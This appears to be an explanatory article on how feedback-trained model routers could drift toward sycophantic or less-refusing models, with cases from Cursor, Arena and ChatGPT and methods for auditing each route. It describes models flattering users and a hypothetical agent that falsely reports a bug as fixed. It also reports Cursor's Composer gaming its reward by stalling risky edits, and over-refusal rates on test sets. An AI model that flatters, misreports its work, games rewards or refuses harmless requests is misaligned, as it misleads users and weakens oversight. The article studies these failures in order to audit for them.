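# When Model Routers Learn from User Feedback: Testing for Drift Toward Pleasing Answers and Auditing Risk Route by Route

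## What a feedback-trained router is and what drift would mean

A model router is software that decides which of several AI models answers a query. The user types into one box, and the router picks a model from a pool whose members differ in price, speed, skill and manner, before any answer is generated. The main reason to do this is to save money. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, use an illustrative price list for September 2026 on which the most expensive models cost about 25 times as much as the cheapest, although small models do just as well on much everyday traffic. They also distinguish model routers from mixture-of-experts models, which route pieces of text among parts of their own network, and from load balancers, which spread requests over interchangeable servers. A model router chooses between products that behave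 differently, so its choices affect what people read.

Some routers learn which model to choose from benchmark scores, while others learn from user feedback, such as votes, thumbs-down clicks, corrections, or the user moving on to the next task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router of the second kind for ChatGPT, and O'Keefe and Volkov's *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* describes one for programmers. An answer can satisfy users because it solved their problem or because it told them what they hoped to hear. A router that cannot distinguish between these might, over months, send more and more traffic to models that flatter users or seldom decline requests.

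### One query, from text to choice

*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built for commercial use. The software turns each request, such as a cover letter pasted in for an opinion, into 424 numbers. Forty of them describe the request's form, such as its length, type of task and formatting cues. The other 384 come from a small language model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For each model in the pool, a separate linear formula converts the 424 numbers into a predicted score. Only the model with the highest score receives the request and runs.

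The score has to weigh quality against price. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, in *Causal LLM Routing*, give the common rule as quality minus a multiple of cost. Where user satisfaction stands in for quality, it becomes:

score = predicted satisfaction − λ × cost

The operator sets λ (lambda), which fixes how much satisfaction a saved cent is worth. Suppose model A has a predicted satisfaction of 0.80 and costs 1 cent per answer, while model B has 0.84 and costs 3 cents. With λ at 0.01 for each cent, A scores 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 and B scores 0.84 − 0.03 = 0.81, so the router sends the cover letter to B. With λ at 0.03, A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.75, so the router sends it to A. The two tie when λ is 0.02, because B's extra 0.04 of predicted satisfaction equals the penalty for its extra 2 cents.

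The formula does not include the reason for B's four points. Sharper advice would justify sending B the query, but the router also sends it there if the points come from warmer praise for bad letters.

Versions of the rule differ in how they combine quality and cost. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies quality by (1 − λ) and cost by λ, which expresses the same trade-off on a scale from 0 to 1. Bao and colleagues subtract cost, delay and technical failures from the reward, the number that the router learns to maximise, so the router's formulas predict a figure with these deductions already made. By default, quality has a weight of 1.0, cost 0.4 and delay 0.3. The quality number comes from whatever source the operator connects: a benchmark grader, an automatic check, another model acting as judge, or user feedback. The same program can therefore be a correctness-trained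 router in one company and a satisfaction-trained router in another.

In some designs, the weight given to satisfaction relative to cost adjusts automatically. The router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) must satisfy users with a fixed share of its answers, on a yes-or-no measure, and it keeps a running tally of the shortfall. Each dissatisfied user raises the tally, and a higher tally gives predicted satisfaction more weight against cost.

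### How routers learn from feedback

The oldest source of predictions for feedback-trained routers is votes. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, used about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Any particular pair of models had too few comparisons to learn from, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard rank and called the top two tiers strong and the third weak. They then trained a predictor to estimate the probability that a strong model beats a weak one on a given query. The operator picks a threshold, and queries at or above it go to the strong model while the rest go to the weak one. Raising the threshold therefore saves money, much as raising λ does. On public benchmarks, the method cut costs by more than half without loss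 of quality.

The replies that Ong and colleagues left out of the training data matter more for drift than what they kept, which was the query and the identity of the winning model. A router trained this way can learn that people who ask for opinions on their poems prefer strong models, but it cannot learn whether those models criticise better or more kindly. Ong and colleagues also added about 1,500 exam questions with known answers and about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, so user approval was only part of the training signal.

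An operator with a running service can also train a router on its own logs. The ideal training set would hold every model's answer to every query, and Bao and colleagues built one with ten models' answers to 5,000 prompts. Such a set is expensive to build and becomes outdated whenever a new model comes out. Logs cost nothing extra, but each entry records the outcome only for the model that the old router chose. Tsiourvas and colleagues show why naive training on such logs misleads. If the old router sent the hardest queries to the most expensive model, that model's users will appear less satisfied than they would have been on an average query. Their correction estimates how likely the old router was to pick each model for each query, reweights the outcomes accordingly, and combines the result with a direct prediction of the outcome. It works if either estimate is right, provided that every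 model had some chance of receiving every kind of query and that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice and the outcome. The correction removes the bias introduced by the old router's choices, but it doesn't change what the outcome measures, so the result is still an estimate of user satisfaction.

Both methods so far are offline, so the router stops learning before it goes live. An online router keeps learning from each answer, and researchers usually treat it as a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler finds out only what the machine he played pays. "Contextual" means that the router reads the query's features before choosing a model. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, note that a deployed router observes the result for the model it called and learns nothing about the alternatives.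 It therefore has to explore by sometimes choosing a model that does not look best. Bao and colleagues do this by adding a bonus to each model's score that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction. After the answer, the router updates only the chosen model's formula. The operator can also freeze the router by turning off updates. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, call two models for each query and learn from which reply the user prefers, arguing that people compare replies more reliably than they rate them.

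A router trained by bandit learning gets feedback only on the models it chooses, so once it stops sending queries to a model, it has no new feedback that could raise its estimate of that model. An early lead can therefore last a long time, whether a model earned it with correct answers or with agreeable ones. When Bao and colleagues trained several bandit variants from scratch on a pool of ten models, one variant ended up sending 72.8% of queries to a single model and using about two models in all. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) proposes making up for the missing feedback by predicting rewards for the models the router did not choose, but predictions trained on user satisfaction would still favor whatever users reward.

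### Sycophancy, justified refusal and over-refusal

"Agreeable" needs a stricter definition, because much agreement is correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count a reply as sycophantic only when the model goes along with a claim, a preference or a user's opinion of himself that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn a similar idea into a test with three required conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the reply moves toward that cue; and the move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Politeness, warmth and sympathy do not count by themselves. Li and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items, but it sorts ordinary cases well.

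A marketing manager tells a model that she averaged twelve monthly conversion rates to get the yearly rate, and asks whether her slide is ready. If some months had far more visitors than others, her figure is wrong, and a reply that only praises the layout and wishes her luck is sycophantic, even though it contains no false sentence. If every month had the same number of visitors, her figure would be right and the same reply would be fine. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires knowing whether the user was right, so counting how often a model agrees is not enough.

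Refusals need the same care. A refusal is justified when the model should decline the request, and is an over-refusal when the request is harmless. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public rulebook for how its models should behave, gives two examples that differ by a few words. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the assistant should give the office number, and withholding it on privacy grounds would be an over-refusal. If the user then explains that he meant her personal mobile number, the assistant should decline.

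*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on such pairs, with 250 safe prompts (such as how to kill a Python process, a running program) and 200 unsafe counterparts (such as how to kill a person). Llama 2, a Meta model from that year, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when run with its original instructions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refuse only 0.4 to 2.8% of the time on XSTest, but 15.2 to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. Models therefore still differ a good deal in how readily they refuse, and a router can select on that difference.

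Two things complicate counting refusals in a routed system. First, some refusals come from the provider's filter rather than the model. On one set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, the same study found that the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused only another 6.2%. Second, some requests are hard to classify as harmless or harmful. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help in getting around unjust or absurd rules. Refusing these may be wrong even though they involve breaking a rule. An auditor has to decide how to classify such requests before counting, because otherwise a fall in refusals could mean either less over-refusal or fewer justified refusals.

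### What can change, and who has to change it

Drift is a change over time in how sycophantic the routed system as a whole is, or in how readily it refuses. It can happen because traffic shifts between models, because the models change, or because the queries change.

Users can get more flattery without any model being retrained, because the router can send more of their queries to a model that flatters more. Suppose one model flatters on 10% of a certain kind of query and another on 30%. If the router moves half of the first model's traffic to the second, the flattery rate for those queries rises from 10% to 20%. This is the mix effect. A bandit shifts traffic through its ordinary updates, and an operator shifts it by changing λ or adding a model to the pool. A product decision can also shift it overnight. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old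 habits* reports that OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on its $5 plan, who then got one fast, cheap model by default. Safety tests of each model in isolation would show no change in any of these cases.

Bao and colleagues found that rewording a query changed the selected model in 16.7% of cases, largely because the top candidates' scores were so close. Where margins are that small, a slight increase in predicted satisfaction for agreeable answers could redirect a noticeable share of traffic. This is an inference from the margins, and nobody has measured the effect.

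The within-model effect is the part of drift that comes from changes in the models themselves, as when a provider ships a new version. Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that training on human preferences strengthens it whenever agreeing answers are over-represented among the best-rewarded ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that it arises mainly earlier, while the model learns from raw text and from example answers. This dispute matters less for a router because, if the models in its pool differ in sycophancy when they enter it, the router can drift by choosing the more sycophantic ones more often, whichever stage caused the difference.

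Queries also change, and Chiang and colleagues mention shifting fashions and the difference between working hours and leisure. More requests for personal advice in the evening could raise the system's sycophancy even if neither the router nor the models changed. This source of change is hard to separate from the router's own influence because, as Xue and colleagues point out, the chosen model's reply shapes what the user asks next.

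### The two open questions

The first question is whether selecting models on user satisfaction and cost favours those that please users or refuse less. No published study has tracked sycophancy in a deployed router over time, so the evidence is indirect. Separate findings cover what users reward, how models differ, and how routers turn predictions into traffic.

The second question is how to check the risk, and it needs an answer even if the answer to the first is no. An average over all traffic can hide failures on one kind of query. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that answers 99% of queries correctly but fails on every question about one type of drug interaction. A router that sends everything to this model meets a 99% target, yet fails every patient who asks about that interaction. To find such a failure, an auditor has to measure harm separately for each route, meaning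 one kind of query and the model the router sends it to, using the queries that route actually receives.

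## Establish what the router is rewarded for

The auditor should first find out what goes into the router's reward, whatever the operator calls it. They should list every signal, along with its weight, its delay, and any unwanted behaviour that would also raise the reward.

An operator may express the weights as a threshold or a spending limit. The delay before the operator records a signal matters because bad answers often come to light slowly. The marketing manager who got only praise for her wrong conversion rate would probably like the reply that afternoon, but like it less after her boss checked the figure. If the operator records the signal within a minute, it will miss her later reaction.

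The list should also cover what operators do with each signal outside training. They may use it to tune thresholds, test a router before launch, and decide whether to keep the router. If they use one signal for all of this, the later checks will repeat its errors.

### Cursor Router: moving on counts as success

Cursor, whose programming tool uses AI agents to write and edit code, launched its router on July 22, 2026. It trained the router on more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the reward. An agent's turn counts as a success if the user then goes on to another task and as a failure if he corrects the agent. O'Keefe and Volkov also assign each turn a cost, which includes the extra expense of switching models mid-conversation.

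The router chooses a model in two stages. A predictor called Compass first estimates whether the user will be satisfied with the response, whichever model gives it. Turns likely to satisfy the user stay with Grok, the cheap model in the pool, and the others go on to the second stage. Cursor treats the prediction as a measure of difficulty, because users rarely correct simple work such as a commit (saving a set of code changes). On live traffic, 96% of the turns that Compass rated most likely to succeed drew a positive signal, compared with 71% of those it rated least likely.

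That gap shows Compass predicts users' next moves well. Whether it measures difficulty is less clear, since users also make few corrections when they cannot judge the answer. A beginner who asks whether his password storage is safe may accept a confident wrong answer and move on. If many beginners do so, Compass will rate such questions as easy and leave them with the cheapest model. This is an inference from the design. An auditor could check it by having experts grade a sample of turns that Compass rates as safe.

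In the second stage, Cursor sorts turns by the kind of work and compares how the models have done on each kind. For example, O'Keefe and Volkov found Opus strong on database queries and Fable strong on debugging. A more expensive model becomes eligible for a kind of work only if it clears a "one-sided 75%" threshold, which means roughly that Cursor is 75% confident that the model does that work better than the cheap model. This standard is loose, because a model that is no better than the cheap one would still clear it about one time in four by chance.

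An optimizer then picks the mix of eligible models with the largest predicted gain in satisfaction while keeping the average cost per turn within a budget. The budget plays the same role as λ in the scoring rule, except that the operator sets a spending limit and that limit determines how satisfaction is traded against cost. When the budget is tight, a model that gains two points of satisfaction for one extra cent will beat a model that gains three points for two cents. The optimizer therefore favors models that please users at low cost, and praise costs very little to produce.

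#### A false "done", an objection and a refusal

Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a login bug, but it has not. The programmer believes the report and starts on something else, so the turn counts as a success. Two days later he finds the bug and asks for another fix. O'Keefe and Volkov describe no step that would link this request to the earlier turn and change its score. If he complains within the same conversation but several turns late, the failure may be counted against whichever model answered last.

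In a hypothetical example of how this could move traffic, a cheap model and an expensive one each get 100 tasks. The cheap model finishes 80 and admits that it failed at the other 20. The expensive model finishes 75, admits 5 failures and wrongly reports 20 tasks as done. Users correct every admitted failure but notice only half of the false reports. The cheap model is then credited with 80 successes and the expensive one with 85, made up of 75 finished tasks and 10 unnoticed false reports. By the usual statistical approximation, 100 turns per model would give about 82% confidence in this lead, which is enough to clear Cursor's threshold. More data would only raise the confidence, because the threshold filters out chance differences but not false reports.

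A warranted objection has the opposite problem. A programmer tells the agent to delete a failing test, and the agent replies that the test has caught a real bug. If the programmer insists, his message looks like a correction. If he agrees, he still needs at least one more turn before moving on, and the score depends on how Cursor classifies his reply. If the agent deletes the test without comment, the programmer can move on at once.

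The reward for a refusal is harder to predict because it depends on what the user does next, not on whether the agent was right to refuse. If the user rephrases the request, that counts as something close to a correction. If they drop it and turn to other work, the refusal counts as a success. If they close the program, there may be no signal.

Cursor's second measure, the keep rate, would catch some of these errors. It is the share of agent-written code that stays in the codebase over time, and programmers tend to remove code that does not work. But it does not measure the value of a good objection when the best result is that the agent writes no code. Cursor uses the keep rate to evaluate models, but the router's reward is satisfaction, and the launch post compares the router with single models mainly on satisfaction and cost. In July the router's Intelligence mode came close to Fable in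 satisfaction at about 60% lower cost. By August, according to O'Keefe and Volkov, it had passed Fable at 68% lower cost. These gains are large, but they could reflect better work or work that users liked more, and an auditor would need the keep rate for each route to begin to tell which.

Cursor has already seen a production reward go wrong in this way, though it was training a model rather than a router. The reward for Composer, its coding model, depended partly on the edits Composer made. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it did not write could not lower its reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and the share of turns with edits would have kept falling. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. A router trained on a similar signal could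 also put off risky edits by sending risky work to whichever model asks the most questions.

By default, Cursor hides the chosen model's name from team members so that they judge the result rather than the brand. This makes the signal cleaner, but a user who notices that some answers flatter him can't tell which model wrote them. As of August 2026, Cursor still only planned to update the router continuously. It had added a model and improved Compass since the launch, so the router changed in releases, and any drift would have come in steps that an auditor can date.

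A coding router can be rewarded for answer quality instead of user satisfaction. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes how Copilot's router learned from pairs of responses, one from a weaker model and one from a stronger model, with scores for several aspects of quality. The router learned where the stronger model's answer was better, and that comparison did not use users' reactions. An auditor would still have to ask who or what gave the scores, since an AI judge can also score agreeable answers higher.

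### Arena's Max: votes and waiting time

Arena, which runs the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, released a router called Max in February 2026. It built Max on more than 5 million votes from the site's visitors. Arena says Max sends each prompt to the most capable model for it, but in practice "most capable" means most likely to win a vote. People usually vote soon after reading two replies, before acting on either, so if voters prefer replies that agree with them, the router can learn that preference.

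Max came first on Arena's overall leaderboard, with a score of 1500. The leaderboard and the router's reward are both based on votes, so the score shows that the router learned its reward well, but flattery could have produced the same result if voters liked it. Arena also tested Max on several fixed benchmarks that it had not explicitly optimised the router for, and the results were on par with the leading models. This is some evidence that the router did not win votes by giving wrong answers. But benchmark questions seldom come from a user who has a mistaken belief or hopes for praise, so good scores on them don't rule out sycophancy.

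The top systems have similar scores. A second version of Max, which also takes waiting time into account, scored 1495 and started its replies more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. On such leaderboards, a 5-point lead means winning about 50.7% of votes. Arena made the faster version the default for ordinary chat, which is reasonable when the difference is less than one vote in a hundred. But with a margin this small, as with the close scores that Bao and colleagues found, a slight preference for warmer replies could decide which model gets the traffic.

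The weight on speed also varies by task. For a later version, Arena favoured quality when users edit a single image and leaned more toward speed when they edit several. Arena also measured speed in different ways. For text, it measured the time until the first words appear, but for web-page code it measured the time until the whole answer is ready, because users see nothing before that. This difference largely explains why Max sent more web-page coding traffic to versions of Claude Opus 4.5 than one might expect. An auditor who asks only for "the weight on delay" would miss both how the weight varies by task and how delay is measured.

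Arena also publishes the share of traffic that each model receives, which auditors will want. On prompts with images, Max sent 62% to one OpenAI chat model, and sending the other 38% to other models gained it 12 points. Arena updates Max periodically as new models come out. Comparing the shares before and after an update would show where traffic moved, but not whether answers became more flattering.

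### ChatGPT: three signals and several company decisions

OpenAI launched its router for ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said the router was continuously trained on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness, but it did not say how much each signal counted.

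This reward is the broadest of the three because it includes measured correctness, which should restrain a router that would otherwise learn only to please. But correctness can be measured only where someone can establish the right answer, as in mathematics or code. For a request to comment on a poem or a plan to quit a job, the router would have had to rely mainly on preferences and switching, and flattery is hardest to detect in answers to such requests. Switching is also ambiguous. A user who leaves the fast model for the reasoning model may want a better answer, one who goes the other way may be tired of waiting, and one who returns to an older model may miss its style.

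The router's first days show how hard it is to attribute a change in traffic to learning. On August 8, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the automatic switcher had been broken for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. He also said that the company was adjusting the router's decision boundary and doubling usage limits for Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two days later, Altman reported that the share of users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users (quoted in Willison, 2025). These figures count people, not queries, so they don't measure how often each person used a reasoning model. The rise came within days of the launch, while staff were still changing the system by hand, and was probably due more to the router's existence than to anything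 the router learned from feedback.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that the aim was to maximise choice, since users could still select the reasoning model themselves. It told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder, drawing on WIRED's report, also cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder pointed to cost as well, since reasoning models are expensive to run.

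These explanations are compatible, because people who dislike waiting may both complain and come back less often. But the link to daily users comes from a single anonymous source. Since nobody in these accounts claims that the router had begun to favour flattering answers, the episode is better evidence about how companies treat routers than about what routers learn.

People at OpenAI made the December 2025 change with users' reactions in view, whereas a router that learns from feedback changes its own choices. An auditor has to look for learned changes in the training data and successive versions of the router, and for company decisions in release notes, reports of experiments and internal messages about why someone moved a threshold. Freezing the router stops only the learned changes.

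A company can change how much reasoning an answer gets without changing the router or the choice of model. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of its GPT-5.2 reasoning model because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. Until then, users who chose Extended got less thinking under the same model name and setting. An auditor's log should therefore record how much reasoning each answer received, as well as which model gave it.

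During 2026, OpenAI gave users back the choice between quick and reasoned answers almost everywhere. In the spring, it made automatic switching optional for paying users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in August one model took over both kinds of answer on the Plus and Pro plans, with a slider for how much thought each answer gets. On September 14, OpenAI ended automatic switching from quick to reasoned answers on those plans, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons. Free users have a default model and a button that makes it think longer. In late November, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for ordinary chat.

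Some automatic choices remain. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically in Business workspaces when the user has selected the quick setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of the strongest model are moved to an older one. That rule depends on usage, not feedback, but it still changes which model answers. For most ChatGPT users, though, a rise in flattery in late 2026 would more likely come from a change in the model than from a router sending traffic to a different one.

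### Signals and what they could reward by accident

The table lists the signals an auditor is most likely to encounter. The last column shows possibilities to test, since a signal can reward a behaviour in principle without doing so often enough to matter. The public descriptions of the three routers give no numerical weights, so an auditor would have to get them from the operator.

| Signal | Use in the three cases | When it arrives | What it could reward by accident |
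|---|---|---|---|
| Vote between two replies | Main signal for Max; ChatGPT's "preference rates" may include such votes | Soon after reading, usually before the user acts on the answer | Agreement, a confident tone, attractive layout |
| Thumbs up or down | No operator names it; ChatGPT's "preference rates" may include it | Soon after reading, and only from users who click | Praise, and compliance with requests the model should decline |
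| Retry | ChatGPT offers it; OpenAI does not list it among the router's signals | Within minutes | Answers that look complete at first sight; fewer refusals of any kind |
| Correction, or moving on | Main signal for Cursor Router | With the user's next message | False reports of success; silence where the model should object |
| Model switch | ChatGPT's router from August 2025 | During the conversation or later | Speed, or a manner the user is used to |
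| Return visit | Not a known training signal; one unnamed source in The Decoder links daily users to OpenAI's removal of the router | Days or weeks later | Short waits, pleasant company, dependence on the product |
| Cost | Budget in Cursor Router | As soon as the answer is complete | Skipped checks, and cheap models that please users without doing better work |
| Verified correctness | ChatGPT's router from August 2025 | Minutes for an automatic test, longer for a human grader | Answers that pass the test without solving the problem; neglect of questions that have no checkable answer |

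## Test whether the feedback rewards agreement

An auditor can use a service's logs to test whether votes, thumbs-up clicks and users moving on reward agreement. The auditor samples logged answers along with the feedback on each one. A grader first judges whether the user's claim deserved agreement, then how far the answer agreed. The auditor estimates how much agreement changes the feedback, holding correctness, length and topic fixed. The auditor then repeats the estimate by comparing models, because a router chooses between models.

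### Grade the claim before the answer

The sample should consist of queries in which users claim something, hope for something or show their own work, since other queries give the model nothing to agree with. Each entry should include everything the model saw, such as stored facts about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the query raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The auditor should hide the feedback and the model's name from the grader.

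Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader is a language model that first labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based (a matter of faith or morals) or unverifiable (a personal experience). It then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), with clarifying questions, neutral replies and omissions in the middle. It flags inappropriate agreement when an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback when an answer strongly challenges a valid claim.

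On this scale, the reply that only praised the marketing manager's layout counts as an omission. If she pasted in a table showing that visitor numbers varied widely, her claim is invalid and the grader flags the reply. If the table leaves out visitor numbers, her claim is unsupported, and a good answer asks for them.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority found inappropriately agreeable, but also 24 of the 168 that the majority cleared. On another 99 examples that were not in the grader's instructions, it matched expert labels 93% of the time.

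False alarms would matter more on ordinary traffic, where sycophancy is probably rarer than in that test set. If 10 answers in 100 are sycophantic and the grader's error rates stay the same, the grader will flag those 10 and about 13 of the other 90, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. People should check a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers for each kind of query, and the auditor should use the results to correct the measured sycophancy rates.

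Graders also disagree with one another. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade the same comparisons, any two models gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement for 71 to 78% of answers. Any two matched in only 54 to 61% of cases when judging which of two answers was more agreeable, or whether they tied. Random errors like these tend to hide a real effect, but a bias that graders share can create a false one. If graders mistake warmth for agreement and users like warmth, the test will seem to show that users reward sycophancy when they are only rewarding warmth.

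### Estimate the effect on feedback

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, offer a method for the next step. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

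probability that people prefer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they tie. Each α measures how much that feature counts when all the others tie, and σ turns the sum into a probability. An α of 0.2 for agreement would mean that the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers wins 55% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of preference, and many later papers cite this result to explain why models are sycophantic.

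But that feature did not separate true beliefs from false ones, so some of the effect may come from people rightly preferring an answer that confirmed something true. An auditor should fit one α for claims that deserved agreement and another for claims that did not, because only the second measures a reward for sycophancy. Where users see a single answer and then click, correct it or move on, the same regression can use that answer's features to predict whether the feedback was positive.

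The test must hold topic fixed because both sycophancy and approval vary with it. Willison quotes Anthropic as reporting sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. If people also give a thumbs-up more often after conversations about relationships than after ones about spreadsheets, agreement will appear to increase approval even if it doesn't.

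Length and correctness are harder to control for. An answer that corrects the user tends to be longer because it has to explain why, so holding length fixed can remove part of the real effect. The auditor should report the estimate both with and without length. Endorsing a false claim is also a mistake, and if the auditor counts it in the correctness score, the regression will attribute the effect of agreement to correctness. The score should therefore cover only the rest of the answer, which in the manager's case is the advice about her slide's layout.

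The auditor needs a large sample because the effects can be small. If a service's users behaved like the Chatbot Arena voters described below, the auditor would need about 500 pairs of answers for an 80% chance of detecting a preference for the more agreeable answer. Detecting the much weaker preference for inappropriate agreement would take about 3,500 pairs. Few routes will have that many, so the auditor will often have to pool data from similar routes.

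### Repeat the estimate between models

So far the estimate could come entirely from variation in one model's answers. A router compares the average feedback each model receives on a kind of query, so agreement affects its choices only to the extent that the models differ in how much they agree with users.

Suppose undeserved agreement raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 10 percentage points. If model A gives such agreement on 10% of relationship questions and model B on 30%, B's predicted satisfaction will be 2 points higher for this reason alone (0.10 × 0.20). With λ set to 0.01 for each cent of cost, B could cost 2 cents more per answer and still tie with an otherwise equal A. If both models gave undeserved agreement equally often, this bias in the feedback would not shift traffic between them.

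The two estimates can also conflict. Users may like each model's more agreeable answers but dislike the most agreeable model because its code fails. A model that validates nearly everything may show no effect of agreement within its own answers, because it gives hardly any frank answers for comparison. It may still draw traffic from franker models.

To get the estimate between models, the auditor needs queries that two models answered or that the operator assigned to models at random. For each kind of query, the auditor measures one model's lead in approval over the other, then adds undeserved agreement to the regression and measures the lead again. If a lead of 4 points shrinks to 1, agreement accounts for up to 3 of those points. It may account for less, because a model that agrees more may also be warmer or quicker, and a pool of five or ten models is too small to separate the effects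 of all these traits.

### Evidence from votes and thumbs

Chatbot Arena votes closely resemble the feedback a router learns from. The two answers in a pair usually come from different models, and both Ong and colleagues and Arena have trained routers on these votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 12,759 of the comparisons for agreeableness. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of them, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Among the pairs that differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. The share was nearly identical in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries chose among four answers, it was only about 52%.

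Much of this preference is harmless. When users made valid factual claims in Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 14.2 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable, and the voters were right to prefer agreement. They also disliked wrongful corrections, since only the losing answer strongly challenged a valid claim in 6.3% of pairs, while only the winner did in 2.2%. Inappropriate agreement gave answers a smaller advantage, with only the winner showing it in 10.9% of pairs and only the loser in 8.8%. A router trained on such votes would learn partly to avoid models that dispute valid claims, which is an improvement.

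The worrying result is that Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, such as a user's insistence that he was entitled to read his girlfriend's messages. The margin on such claims was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. When Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the margin was −3.5 points. The overall Arena margin rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones.

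These raw margins do not control for length, quality or which model wrote the answer, so the same pattern could appear if stronger models were also more tactful. That makes them weaker evidence that voters reward agreement itself. It matters less for predicting how a router would behave, since the router would learn from the same raw votes.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in a deployed product. It studied Claude.ai conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Sycophantic validation was the most common cause of the false-belief risk. In the feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

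This is the only evidence here that uses real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a running service. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. If users give more thumbs-up in personal conversations, topic could explain part of the difference in ratings. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

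### Experiments on what people prefer

Experiments that vary sycophancy while keeping the underlying model the same have produced conflicting results. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled assistants for three turns each. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, but one affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which assistant they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose the others to say that their pick understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

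By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants rated a more sycophantic AI model less useful than an ordinary one and enjoyed it less. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though this result was weak (p < 0.10). The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions out of a set of thirty, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to give to a stranger. Some decided alone, some chatted first with the ordinary model, and some with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model was already 29 points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the instruction increased this gap to 59 points.

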